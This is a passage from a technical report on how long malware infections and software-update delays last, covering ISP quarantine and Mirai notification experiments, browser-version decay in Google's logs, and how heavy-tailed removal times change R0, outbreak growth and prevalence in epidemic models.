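A constant removal rate doesn't fit these numbers. If removal had continued at the rate of the first three days, probably none of the 1,208 customers would still have been infected on day 30, but 89 were. From day 15 on, the remaining infections ended at around 4% a day, with daily rates varying between about 3% and 7% and no clear trend. The number of infected customers had therefore not levelled off by day 30.

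The falling rate may come from a mixture of easy and hard cases. All 21 customers with Gozi, a banking trojan, were clean within 30 days, while Fobber and Rovnix lasted longer than the other common kinds. The researchers suggest that newer malware may resist the standard cleanup tools. Customers also seem to differ in how well they can remove malware. After their first quarantine, 73% were clean, at least for a while. Of those who went through a second quarantine, 53% were clean afterwards, and of those who went through a third, 56%. If every customer had the same chance of success each time, the figure would have stayed near 73%. The researchers think the most likely reason for the drop is that less technically able customers make up more of the later rounds. But some people also learned to get out of quarantine without cleaning anything. Among customers who released themselves from a second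 quarantine, those who stayed infected left after a median of under four hours, compared with eight for those who got clean.

The infections began before the start of the curve. Forty-four of the customers had Downadup, another name for Conficker, and some of those infections could have been years old when the provider sent its first notice. Their age wouldn't matter if the removal rate were constant, but it matters a lot if the rate falls as infections get older. Short infections are more likely to end before anyone notices them, so a sample of existing infections contains too many long-lasting ones. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how many infections would have ended without a notice.

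### Two experiments with Mirai

Mirai runs in a device's memory, so a restart removes it but leaves the weak password that let it in. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which an internet provider randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with cleanup advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. The team checked for active infections using Shadowserver's reports, decoy devices, and about 300,000 unused internet addresses that Mirai devices contact when they scan for victims. If a customer appeared in any of these sources during the 21 days after the two-week trial, the team counted the infection as never having ended.

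The same study tracked customers of the provider's business service and of its cheaper brand, who never got notices and were not part of the random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Still infected after 5 days | Still infected after 14 days | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 40% | 26% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 45% | 23% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 12% | 8% | 26 hours |
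| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | | 26% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no notice | 62 | | 42% | 198 hours |

Quarantine sped up removal compared with the control group (p = 0.036 on a log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves). The email had no measurable effect, but with groups of this size the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The team had chosen the group sizes assuming that cleanup times would have a standard deviation of about 11 hours. The actual standard deviations in the three groups were between 92 and 144 hours, because a few infections ended within the hour and others lasted the full two weeks.

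About 37% of the control group's infections disappeared from the scanning data within an hour. The share remaining fell from 63% to 26% by day 14, an average removal rate of 6.3% per day. If that rate had been constant after the first hour, 46% would have been left on day 5, compared with the 40% observed, a difference of fewer than three customers out of 43. So the control group's curve is consistent with many very short infections followed by removal at a constant rate. In the quarantine group, five customers were still infected on day 5 and three on day 14. Two removals in nine days are too few to tell whether this was the beginning of a plateau or a slow decline.

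How often people switch a device off seems to explain some of the variation. Routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment were more common in the business network, and the team suspects that businesses leave their devices on more. About half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after two weeks, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage devices, but there were too few of each kind for this difference to be statistically significant.

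The team and the provider decided that leaving customers in the control group uninformed for more than 14 days would expose them to unnecessary risk, and the provider then quarantined those who were still in the reports. The study's longest follow-up was of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, in the summer and autumn of 2017. Only five showed signs of Mirai in the next five months. The team could not explain why so few did, given that most of its own test devices caught Mirai again within an hour of a restart.

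*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a second experiment, which randomly assigned 177 Mirai-infected customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary to quarantine, an email notification or a control group in May and June 2019. A fault in the provider's mail server stopped 43 customers from getting their email, and the researchers moved them to the control group. This left 59 customers in quarantine, 16 who got an email and 102 in the control group. The researchers phoned everyone after two weeks, and 95 took part in the survey. Among them, 35 of the 39 quarantined customers were clean, compared with 8 of the 11 who got an email and 23 of the 45 in the control group.

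The control group's 51% is well below the 74% of the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because the 2021 study used a stricter test. The team counted a customer as infected if the customer's address was still scanning the internet in any way, even without Mirai's signature. Some homes had both Mirai and other malware, and the team estimates that competing malware cut the chance of successful cleanup by 54%. Because different kinds of malware compete for the same devices, a rival can also displace Mirai, which a model of Mirai alone would count as a removal even though the device is still infected.

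Many infections also ended without deliberate cleanup. About a third of the control customers in the survey were clean although they reported having done nothing. The paper gives each customer's status after two weeks, not day by day, so it shows how much notices help but not whether the removal rate changes as an infection gets older.

### Malware that survives a restart

Çetin and colleagues expected removal rates to fall from Mirai's high levels once malware for the kinds of devices Mirai infects could survive a restart. QSnatch, which infects QNAP network storage devices, can survive a restart and, according to *Dear customer, critters are crawling through your precious files*, embeds itself more deeply in the device than Mirai does.

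Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, compared how long Windows malware, Mirai and QSnatch infections lasted among 760 customers of an internet provider. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch infections remained, while most or all of the others had ended. In the earlier experiment, the share of Mirai infections remaining fell to 30% in less than 14 days, even when customers received no notice.

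At a constant rate, 30% survival after 180 days means a removal rate of 0.67% per day, a half-life of 104 days and a mean duration of 150 days. But that single measurement also fits a case in which 30% of owners never clean the device and the rest do so within weeks. After 360 days, 9% of the infections would remain in the first case and 30% in the second.

The owners the team interviewed did not report difficulty following the cleanup instructions, although their infections lasted longer. An owner who has followed the instructions and thinks the device is clean has no reason to try again, which would make the removal rate fall as infections age even if every owner were equally careful.

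### Hacked websites and vulnerable servers

The 2018 quarantine study cites figures from Li and colleagues, who measured how fast website owners cleaned up after Google detected that their sites were compromised. Owners had cleaned 6.6% of the sites within a day, 27.9% within two weeks and 41.2% within a month. As a continuous rate among sites still compromised, removal was 6.8% per day on the first day, averaged 2.0% per day for the rest of the first two weeks and 1.3% per day after that. Li and colleagues covered more than 760,000 sites, so chance can't explain the decline in the rate. Most of the sites were still compromised after a month, though cleanup was continuing.

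Many other notification studies follow machines that are vulnerable but not infected. *Tell me you fixed it* covers 1,688 customers of one provider who were running servers that attackers could abuse to flood other people's networks. Of the customers the provider quarantined, 87% fixed the problem. This is evidence that quarantine gets people to act, but fixing an uninfected machine does not end an infection. In the SIR model, the fix moves the machine out of the susceptible share s and leaves the removal rate γ unchanged. Patching curves, such as those that researchers recorded after the Heartbleed flaw, therefore can't stand in for the survival function of infections.

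### How much follow-up the tail needs

The 2017 quarantine cohort is large enough to test whether a month of data can tell different tails apart. Here are four curves chosen to match its counts from day 3 to day 30:

- Two groups of infections, with 68% ending at 59% per day and 32% at 5% per day.
- A lognormal distribution with a median of 1.8 days.
- A power law, S(t) = (1 + t/1.35)^(−0.8), with a tail exponent of 0.8.
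- Two groups and a third that is never cleaned, with 64% ending at 62% per day, 32% at 7.5% per day and 4% lasting forever.

| Days since notification | Observed | Two groups | Lognormal | Power law | Two groups and 4% never cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 6 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
| 15 | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
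| 30 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 180 | | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 365 | | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Mean duration | | 7.6 days | 12 days | infinite | infinite |

All four curves stay within about two percentage points of the observed counts from day 3 on, a gap that chance could easily cause with 1,208 customers. They fit the first day less well, predicting that 32% to 39% of the infections would end when more than 40% did. Adding a small group of very short infections would correct that. Since R0 is the transmission rate times the mean removal time, the same month of data is compatible with both a modest R0 and an infinite one.

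The four curves predict that about 0, 11, 24 and 48 of the 1,208 customers would still be infected after 180 days. Counting the customers still infected would rule out at least two of the curves and probably three. For a group of 43, the size of the Mirai control group, the curves predict between 0 and 2 infected customers, so a count would rule out almost nothing. A study of the tail therefore needs to follow more than a thousand infections for at least six months.

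The Delft team's published curve for the 2017 cohort stops at day 30, although its data would have supported a longer one. The team had Shadowserver's reports from 10 April to 30 December 2017, so it could have followed customers whom the provider quarantined in April for about eight months and those quarantined in October for two or three. The Kaplan–Meier method can combine follow-ups of different lengths.

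## Software updates, procrastination and mixed populations

Delays in updating software are easier to measure than the lengths of infections because everyone's delay starts on the same day. When a company releases a new version of a web browser, it prompts millions of users at once, and the share who still run the old version t days later estimates S(t). The best evidence that such delays have power-law tails comes from browser records. Researchers have two explanations for these tails. People may leave updates until they have nothing else to do, or some people may be slower than others. Both can produce the same curve for a whole population, but they lead to different expectations for a single machine.

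### Browser versions in Google's logs

A browser sends its name and version number with every request for a web page. Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2010) used Google's server logs to work out what fraction of each browser's users ran each version on a given day, in *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics*. A cookie stopped the same browser from being counted twice in a day. The data run from December 2006 to April 2009, with a gap of almost three months in 2008, although the paper gives the period as more than three years. Google handled over 70% of the world's web searches at the time, so chance hardly affects these fractions, unlike those from infection studies with a few dozen or a few hundred customers.

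The team covered Firefox, Safari, Opera and Chrome. It left out Internet Explorer because the team could not see its minor updates, and because large organisations with their own update policies used that browser. In almost every case, an old version's share fell very fast when its replacement came out, then very slowly. The team analysed 44 of these declines, each lasting between 60 and 600 days, and showed four kinds in detail. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent.

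| Version | Shape of the decline | Share left when the delay grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 1.5.0.8 | Close to exponential | No fixed value |
| Firefox 1.5.0.11 | Power law with exponent about 0.9, then an upward bend | 13% |
| Firefox 3.0.3 | Power law with exponent about 0.5 | 32% |
| Safari 2 | Power law with exponent about 0.3, then an upward bend | 50% |

Maillart and colleagues interpret the upward bends as the start of a plateau formed by users who will never update. All three exponents are below 1, so if the power laws continued forever, the mean delay would be infinite even without a plateau.

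These curves are clear evidence that many users don't update at a constant rate, but weaker evidence for a pure power law. The paper used only 44 of the 309 version histories in the logs, those with a sharp drop followed by a long enough decline. A version whose users all left within three weeks would probably not have qualified, so the selection may favour slow declines. The paper also doesn't compare its fits with a lognormal curve or a mix of exponentials, and 600 days is too short to show that some users will never update.

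The team knew what share of each browser's users ran each version, but not how many users there were. If Firefox gains users and the newcomers install the latest version, the old version's share falls even if no existing user updates. The real delays would then be longer than the curve suggests.

### The claim about Blaster

*Effects of Diversity and Procrastination in Priority Queuing Theory* (Saichev and Sornette, 2009) extends the claim to malware. It states that the share of computers with an old browser, an unpatched flaw or an active worm falls as a power law over years, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Its example of a worm is Blaster, which began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 16 July. But the paper contains no Blaster counts and no exponent for the worm. It cites a 2008 master's thesis from ETH Zurich and a 2009 preprint from the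 same university that Sornette co-authored. The claim therefore adds little to the browser evidence unless the underlying counts measure how long infections last.

Other measurements show that Blaster persisted. Researchers who monitored about 16 million unused internet addresses recorded some 106,000 infected addresses on the worst day. The hourly count then halved about every 12 hours for four days and settled at a fairly steady level. If the halving had continued, the worm would have disappeared within nine days. A year later, up to 4,100 infected addresses a day were still scanning.

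However, most of these were not left over from the first outbreak. Of the addresses recorded in 2004, 99.5% had not appeared in 2003. Part of this change occurred because providers reassign addresses. But even when the researchers compared only the first half of each address, which identifies a much larger block of the internet, 37% of the 2004 blocks had no match in 2003. The worm was moving to new machines as people cleaned or discarded the old ones, so its persistence doesn't show that single infections lasted a year.

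Microsoft staff disagreed about why the Blaster worm persisted. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that the company's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies a day in December 2005. Matthew Braverman, a program manager at Microsoft, blamed computers that nobody would ever update or disinfect, which he called "eternal carriers". His colleague Jason Garms thought the daily removals were reinfections of machines whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original discs and so lost the patch. If Braverman was right, some infections last as long as the machine does, whereas Garms's explanation means that many of the deleted infections may have been only days old.

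The removal counts can't settle this because Microsoft distributed the tool with its monthly updates. A machine that never updates doesn't run the tool, so Braverman's eternal carriers would not appear among the 500 to 800. Jose Nazario of the security firm Arbor Networks offered a third possibility, that home users on dial-up connections were finally getting the tool. In that case, the infections could have been old, but the tool was removing them.

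In the period after Blaster, a speaker at NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, told its members that patching follows "a half-life decay", meaning an exponential decline rather than the long tail others described. Like the power-law claim, this was a summary given without the underlying counts, and both could be true of different periods. Blaster's own decline was close to exponential for its first four days.

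### The update as the last item on the list

Saichev and Sornette explain the power law with a priority queue, a list of tasks in which the most important always come first. Similar models had already explained why people take so long to answer some emails and why Darwin and Einstein took so long to answer some letters. An update often needs a restart, which interrupts everything else, so they put it at the bottom of the list. The user installs it as soon as there is nothing else to do.

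The backlog is the hours of work on the rest of the list. Each new task adds to it, and the user's work reduces it until the next task arrives. If the average task takes as long as the average gap between tasks, the backlog follows a random walk with no trend, and the delay before the update is the time the backlog takes to first reach zero.

Suppose the backlog starts at h hours and typically changes by σ hours from one new task to the next. To find the chance that it has not yet reached zero, imagine letting the walk continue below zero. Once a walk has touched zero it is equally likely to go up or down, so for every such walk that is above zero after n tasks, a mirror-image walk is below. Every walk that is below zero must have crossed it. The chance of having reached zero is therefore twice the chance of being below zero after n tasks, which equals the chance of having moved more than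 h hours from the start in either direction. The users still waiting are represented by the walks that have moved less than h:

S(n) = P(change after n tasks is less than h in either direction) ≈ 0.8h/(σ√n) for large n.

The likely range of the walk widens in proportion to √n, while the band around the starting point stays 2h wide. The share of walks inside the band therefore falls like 1/√n, so when four times as many tasks have arrived, half as many people are still waiting. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1/2, and the exponent doesn't depend on how long particular tasks take, as long as their lengths don't vary too widely.

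The result changes if the backlog tends to shrink or grow. The table uses a starting backlog of 5 hours and a typical change of 1 hour per new task. In the second column, the average task takes 6 minutes less than the average gap between new tasks, and in the fourth it takes 6 minutes more.

| New tasks since the prompt | Still waiting, user with spare time | Still waiting, user in balance | Still waiting, user short of time |
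|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 38% | 68% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 20% | 63% |
| 1,600 | under 0.001% | 10% | 63% |

For a user with spare time, the backlog drifts towards zero and the tail is exponential. If d is the average change in the backlog per task, the drift overtakes the random wandering after about (σ/d)² tasks, which is 100 in this example. With only one minute of spare time per task, it would take 3,600 tasks, so the tail for a user with so little spare time would follow the power law for a long time before it became visibly exponential.

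When a user is short of time, the backlog tends to grow. Some backlogs still reach zero early by chance, but the rest never do. The share of these users who never install the update is 1 − exp(−2hd/σ²), or 63% here. In the model, they cause the plateau.

Maillart and colleagues argue that users should end up near the point where tasks arrive as fast as they are done, because people with spare time find new things to do, while people with too many tasks lose time managing them and cut back. Since nobody balances tasks perfectly, they assume that the average change d differs between users and follows a bell curve.

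Saichev and Sornette show that these differences change the exponent. If the bell curve is centred on balance, the delays of users who eventually update have a tail exponent of 1 instead of 1/2. After a long time t, the only users with spare time who are still waiting are those very close to balance, and their share of the population shrinks like 1/√t. The chance that each of them is still waiting also falls like 1/√t, so the product falls like 1/t. If users cluster more tightly around balance, the exponent lies between 1/2 and 1. The model would need such a cluster to explain Firefox 2, whose decline had an exponent of 2/3 in the 2009 preprint.

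Maillart and colleagues reproduce all 44 declines by adjusting the centre and width of the bell curve. For Firefox 3.0.3, the fit requires nearly everyone to be in balance, and for 1.5.0.8 it requires nearly everyone to have spare time. For 1.5.0.11, it has most users with spare time but about one in six short of it, which produces the upward bend.

The fits don't test the explanation, though, because the team inferred users' spare time from the same curves it is supposed to explain, instead of measuring it. The model also assumes that people finish everything else, including games and chatting, before they install an update.

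### Procrastination

The balanced queue gives an exponent of 1/2, and differences between users can raise it, but Safari 2's decline had an exponent of about 0.3. Saichev and Sornette explain slower declines by assuming that people sometimes put off the update even when they have nothing else to do. At each free moment, the user skips the update with probability z and then has to wait for the next free moment, which may be a long time away.

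Suppose that new tasks arrive at a rate λ when the user is free, and that a free user gets around to the update at a rate λ₁. The chance that a new task arrives first is

z = λ/(λ + λ₁).

If a new task arrives after one hour of free time on average, and the user would need ten free hours on average to get around to the update, z is 10/11 and the user installs the update in the eleventh free period on average. With a balanced queue, the gaps between free periods have the same tail exponent of 1/2 as the first wait, so the share of users who haven't updated falls very slowly when users skip many free periods.

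The tail exponent is still 1/2 eventually, but the curve approaches it slowly. For a strong procrastinator in balance, the share still waiting falls from 72% to 43% over one tenfold increase in time, to 17% over the next and to 5.6% over the one after, which gives apparent exponents of 0.23, 0.40 and 0.48. Someone with data from only the first two stretches could easily report a power law with an exponent of 0.3, as Maillart and colleagues did for Safari 2.

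Saichev and Sornette also show that the procrastination curve equals a weighted sum of exponentials. Exactly the same curve could therefore come from a population in which nobody procrastinates and each machine has its own constant rate.

### Machines with different constant rates

Suppose each machine has a constant chance γ per day that its owner updates or cleans it, but γ differs between machines. If there are only a few groups with different rates, the distribution of infection durations has an exponential tail, as in the earlier two-group example, but a continuous range of rates down to zero can produce a true power law.

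The easiest case to calculate is a gamma distribution of rates (the name has nothing to do with the symbol γ). Its density is

f(γ) = θ^k γ^(k−1) exp(−θγ)/Γ(k),

where θ is a number of days, k sets the shape, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is k/θ. A small k means that rates are very unequal, with many machines close to zero. The share of machines left after t days is the average of exp(−γt) over this distribution:

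S(t) = (θ^k/Γ(k)) ∫ γ^(k−1) exp(−(θ + t)γ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to infinity.

The integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma distribution, with θ + t in place of θ, so it equals Γ(k)/(θ + t)^k. The constants cancel and leave

S(t) = (θ/(θ + t))^k.

This is a power law with tail exponent k. The area under it is the mean removal time, which is θ/(k − 1) if k is above 1 and infinite if k is 1 or less. With k = 2 and θ = 24 days, the median is 10 days and the mean is 24. With k = 1 and θ = 10 days, the median is also 10 days but the mean is infinite. This second case is the power law in the report's first table. The power law fitted to the Delft quarantine cohort has k = 0.8 and θ = 1.35 days.

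The removal rate for the whole population is k/(θ + t), which falls with time although no machine's rate changes. The fast machines leave first, so the slow ones make up more and more of those that remain. For k = 1 and θ = 10 days:

| Days | Machines left | Average removal rate among them | Share of them with a rate below 1% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% per day | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% per day | 18% |
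| 100 | 9.1% | 0.9% per day | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% per day | over 99.9% |

The infinite mean comes from machines with rates extremely close to zero. When k is 1, a group of machines that is ten times slower is also ten times smaller, so each group adds about the same amount to the mean, roughly 23 days, and the series of groups never ends. In practice, people eventually replace their machines, which makes the mean finite. If every machine in the example also had a constant replacement rate of 20% per year, the mean would be about 47 days, and the median would hardly change.

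Nobody has measured the distribution of rates, and the gamma distribution is a convenient assumption, but it can approximate the kinds of decline that Maillart and colleagues found. A k of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 gives the three power laws, and a very large k with a correspondingly large θ gives something close to an exponential. Adding a group with a rate of exactly zero produces a plateau.

Some recent work still assumes exponential delays. *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates* (Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens, 2024) proposes a risk score that rises with the time t a user takes to install an update, through the term 1 − exp(−t/μ), where μ is the average number of days people take. If delays have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 or less, that average has no stable value. The 48 Windows users surveyed in the study could also answer "never" when asked how long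 they wait to update, but with exponential delays everyone eventually updates.

### Telling the explanations apart

Repeated delays on the same machine could help separate the two explanations, which the declining share of an old browser version can't do. In the example with k = 1 and θ = 10 days, the median delay for all machines is 10 days. If each machine keeps its rate from one update to the next, the expected median for the next update is 46 days for a machine that took 100 days to install the last one, and 5 days for a machine that took a single day. If all users were alike and in balance, the last delay would be almost no help in predicting the next one, provided enough time had passed for the old backlog to clear.

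A correlation between delays would show that users differ in a lasting way, but it would not rule out a queue, since some people may always be busier than others. Ruling out a queue would require many delays from each machine. If a machine's delays follow an exponential distribution, a constant rate is enough to explain them. If they have a power-law tail, something about the owner's behaviour must produce it, such as a queue or procrastination. Google's logs came close to allowing this test because the cookie identified individual browsers, but the researchers had access only to daily shares.

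Some evidence supports lasting differences between users. In the Delft quarantine study, customers in their second quarantine succeeded less often than customers in their first. In the survey by Tamanna and colleagues, about 15% of users said they always hesitated to install updates and 25% said they often did. This suggests people differ in their habits, although the sample was small and the answers were self-reported.

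Another test is to split the machines by country, type of owner or operating system. If a power law comes from mixing machines with different rates, each group's curve should be closer to an exponential. If every machine has the same heavy-tailed delay, every group's curve should have the same heavy tail. The Conficker data favour mixing, since counts fell almost exponentially within countries but at different rates between them. Asghari and colleagues found that differences in computer infrastructure and in the use of unlicensed software explained much of that variation. However, the counts reflect new infections as well as removals.

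Neither explanation easily accounts for how people left two versions of Firefox 1.5. The users were presumably much the same people, yet nearly all of them left version 1.5.0.8 quickly while many lingered on 1.5.0.11. If every machine had a fixed update rate, the two curves should look alike. If spare time determined the delay, the same people would have had to become much busier between the two releases. Maillart and colleagues suggest that complications may have made the later update harder to install, in which case the delay would depend on the update as well as the user.

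### From updating to removing malware

Evidence about updates applies most directly when the update itself removes the malware. From January 2004, Microsoft offered a tool that deleted Blaster and installed the missing patch, and it later distributed such tools with its monthly updates. On a machine cleaned this way, the infection lasts until the owner or the automatic update system installs the update.

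Even then, infected machines are not a typical sample of machines. Blaster appeared 26 days after the patch, so it could infect only unpatched machines. In the example with k = 1 and θ = 10 days, 28% of machines would still have been vulnerable. Because the fast updaters had already patched, the remaining delays would follow the same formula with θ = 36 days, and their median would be 36 days instead of 10. A worm that exploits an old flaw therefore starts among the slow updaters, and its removal times would have a longer median than the update delays of the whole population.

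Infections also differ from browser updates in other ways. A browser tells its user about a new version, but the owner of an infected machine may not know about the infection, in which case removing it isn't in their queue of tasks. Conficker also turned off Windows updates, which lowered the chance that an update would remove it.

Attempts at removal can also fail. According to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, one internet provider contacted the same customer 36 times about Conficker. Each time the customer claimed to have cleaned the machine, and each time the infection came back. A model that explains long infections only by procrastination would miss such failures, although they would look the same as delay in a sinkhole's logs.

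Infections can also end for reasons unrelated to the owner's attitude to updates, such as a restart or the purchase of a new computer. A new threat can lead owners to clean up an old one, as the Michelangelo scare did in 1992. According to a lecture from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, the arrival of Blaster led to the removal of 80% of infections with another worm, Code Red 2. These infections came from a later re-release, as the original Code Red 2 had shut itself down as programmed. Neither a queue model nor a mix of constant removal rates would predict such a drop.

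## Thresholds when every machine can reach every other

Queues, procrastination and lasting differences between machines produce different distributions of removal times, and the data often fit several of them. The persistence threshold depends only on the distribution's mean, but the mean is hard to estimate when a few infections last far longer than the rest. Two kinds of malware with the same R0 can also spread at very different speeds.

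### R0 for any distribution of removal times

In the basic SIR and SIS models, any infected machine can reach any susceptible one, and it infects others at a constant rate β until its infection ends. *Functional Limit Theorems for Non-Markovian Epidemic Models* (2020) sets up both models this way and draws each new infection's removal time from the same distribution, which can have any shape.

An infection lasts longer than t days with probability S(t). If every other machine is susceptible, it therefore causes βS(t)dt new infections on average in the short interval dt after day t. Adding these up over all ages gives

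R0 = β ∫ S(t) dt = βE[T], with t running from 0 to infinity.

The formula R0 = βE[T], where E[T] is the mean removal time, reduces to β/γ when the removal rate is a constant γ. Ball, Britton and Neal (2014) point out in *On expected durations of birth-death processes* that R0 depends on the removal times only through their mean. If β is 0.2 per day and the mean is 10 days, R0 is 2 whether every infection lasts exactly 10 days or most last an hour and a few last for months.

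The derivation assumes that the mean infection duration is finite, that an infection transmits at the same rate at every age, and that machines that stay infected longer don't transmit faster or slower than others.

### Averaging rates instead of times

If each machine has its own constant removal rate γ, an infection on it lasts 1/γ days on average. The mean over all infections is then the mean of 1/γ, so

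R0 = βE[1/γ].

Averaging the removal rates first and using β/E[γ] underestimates the reproduction number whenever the rates differ. For example, if half the machines lose infections at 5% per day and the other half at 15%, the average rate of 10% gives a mean infection duration of 10 days. The actual means for the two halves are 20 days and 6.7 days, which average 13.3 days.

The error grows quickly as removal rates become more unequal. In the earlier population, 80% of machines lose infections at 9.5% per day and 20% at 0.5%. The average rate is 7.7% per day, which would give a mean duration of 13 days, but the true mean is 48 days. With β at 0.05 per day, a modeller who averages the rates gets R0 = 0.65 and expects the infection to die out, although the true R0 is 2.4.

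A short study leads to this mistake. The removal rate among new infections is the average of all the machines' rates, because the machines with high rates are still infected. Someone who measures removal during the first few days and assumes the rate stays constant is using β/E[γ].

For the gamma distribution of rates, the mean removal time is θ/(k − 1) and the average rate is k/θ, so the true R0 is k/(k − 1) times the value calculated from the average rate. This factor is 2 when k is 2 and 11 when k is 1.1. When k is 1 or less, the mean removal time is infinite, even though the average rate is still finite.

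Estimating R0 from the median removal time can be just as misleading. Suppose removal times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 days, and their logarithm has a standard deviation σ of 2. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), which is 10 × e², or about 74 days. A modeller who assumed an exponential distribution with the same median would get a mean of 10/ln 2, or about 14 days, and would underestimate R0 by a factor of about five.

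### Mostly short infections with the same R0

Suppose that 90% of infections last one day on average and 10% last 91 days on average, with a constant removal rate within each group. The mean removal time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10 days, so R0 is 2 when β is 0.2 per day. The table compares this mixture with a single exponential distribution that has the same mean.

| | Exponential, mean 10 days | 90% short, 10% long |
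|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2 | 2 |
| Median removal time | 6.9 days | 0.8 days |
| Chance that an outbreak from one infection dies out early | 50% | 93% |
| Doubling time once growth is steady | 7 days | 52 days |
| Infections after one week, starting from 1,000 | 2,010 | 160 |

The doubling time comes from the earlier formula in which each past infection counts in proportion to its chance of having lasted until now. Early in an outbreak, when nearly every machine is susceptible, new infections appear at a rate of βi(t). If the number grows like exp(rt), infections that began u days ago were fewer by a factor of exp(−ru), and the growth rate r must satisfy

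1 = β ∫ exp(−ru) S(u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity.

For the exponential distribution, the right-hand side is β/(r + γ), so r = β − γ = 0.1 per day and the number doubles every 6.9 days. For the mixture, the equation becomes

1 = 0.2 × [0.9/(r + 1) + 0.1/(r + 1/91)].

Solving for the growth rate gives r = 0.0133 per day, a doubling time of 52 days. The long infections cause 91% of all transmission, but they do so over months, so each generation of the outbreak takes much longer.

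The number of infections in the mixture also falls at first. If 1,000 machines become infected at once, about 900 of the infections are short, and most of those end within a day or two. The expected number of infected machines drops to about 160 after a week and then rises, returning to 1,000 at about day 144. A defender who watched only the first week would see an 84% decline and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that R0 was well below 1.

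To find the chance that an outbreak dies out early, call it q. The outbreak from one infection dies out only if every outbreak started by the machines it infects also dies out. An infection that lasts T days causes a random number of new ones, with a mean of βT. Since new infections arise at a constant rate, this number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that all the resulting outbreaks die out is exp(−βT(1 − q)). Averaging over removal times gives

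q = E[exp(−βT(1 − q))].

For an exponential distribution with R0 above 1, the solution is q = 1/R0, or 0.50 here. For the mixture, the equation is

q = 0.9/(1 + 0.2(1 − q)) + 0.1/(1 + 18.2(1 − q)),

and the solution below 1 is 0.933. If the first infection is one of the short ones, the outbreak dies out 98.7% of the time. If it is a long one, this falls to 45%.

An outbreak takes off with probability r/β, which is 0.1/0.2 = 50% for the exponential and 0.0133/0.2 = 6.7% for the mixture. This follows because the integral in the growth equation equals (1 − E[exp(−rT)])/r, so r/β = 1 − E[exp(−rT)]. Substituting r = β(1 − q) gives the equation for q, the chance of dying out. Anything that slows growth without changing β also makes each introduction more likely to fail.

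The high chance that an introduction dies out protects a network only if introductions are rare. Under the mixture, ten independent introductions all die out with probability 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, the same probability as for a single introduction under the exponential. A worm that starts on thousands of machines is practically certain to take off.

A defender who estimates R0 from the slow growth can also get too low a value. With a constant removal rate, R0 = 1 + rE[T]. If we put the mixture's growth rate and its correct mean of 10 days into this formula, we get 1.13 instead of 2. The defender would then think that cutting transmission by 12% was enough to stop the malware, when it would take 50%.

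Defenders who can speed up removal should concentrate on the long infections. Ending all the short infections immediately would reduce the mean infection length only from 10 days to 9.1, and R0 to 1.82. If the short infections stayed the same, defenders would have to cut the average long infection from 91 days to 41 to bring R0 down to 1.

### Prevalence when each infection gets a new duration

At the steady level of the SIS model, new infections appear at a rate of βsi and each lasts E[T] days on average, so the share infected is

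i = βsi × E[T].

Dividing by i gives s = 1/(βE[T]) = 1/R0, and so i = 1 − 1/R0. This is the same formula as for a constant removal rate, and it holds for any distribution of T with a finite mean. In the example, both distributions lead to a prevalence of 50%. *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models* (2017) gives the same steady level when removal times vary less than under an exponential distribution.

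Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times*, also allow the times between infection attempts to have any distribution. They replace β/γ with E[M], the average number of times an infected machine tries to infect a given neighbour before its own infection ends. With this change, their equations for prevalence have exactly the same form as the standard ones. If N machines can all reach one another, prevalence is

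i = 1 − 1/((N − 1)E[M]).

Each infected machine has N − 1 neighbours, so R0 is (N − 1)E[M]. When an infected machine tries to infect each neighbour at a constant rate, E[M] is that rate times the mean removal time, whatever the distribution of removal times.

The team simulated 500 fully connected machines. Removal times were exponential, and the times between infection attempts ranged from very irregular to almost regular. The prevalence curves were far apart when plotted against the ratio of the mean removal time to the mean time between attempts, but nearly coincided when plotted against E[M]. The team reports the same agreement when neither set of times is exponential, but the published curves for this network all use exponential removal, so the curves test the infection side of the theory more than the removal side.

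Tang and colleagues simulated 2,500 machines with ten neighbours each, using exponential, lognormal and power-law removal times. Prevalence settled close to the predicted 81%, 82% and 78%, which differ because the three runs had different values of R0. However, their power law had a tail exponent α of 3, so its tail was much lighter than those of the browser updates, which had exponents below 1.

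In the power-law run, prevalence swung above and below its final level before settling. The swings are more likely due to the minimum duration that the power law gives every infection than to long-lived infections, the cause Tang and colleagues propose. All the initial infections began at the same moment, so none could end until the minimum had passed, and then many ended together. With a mixture of constant removal rates, infections have no minimum duration, and prevalence near its steady level settles without such swings even if the distribution of durations has a heavy tail.

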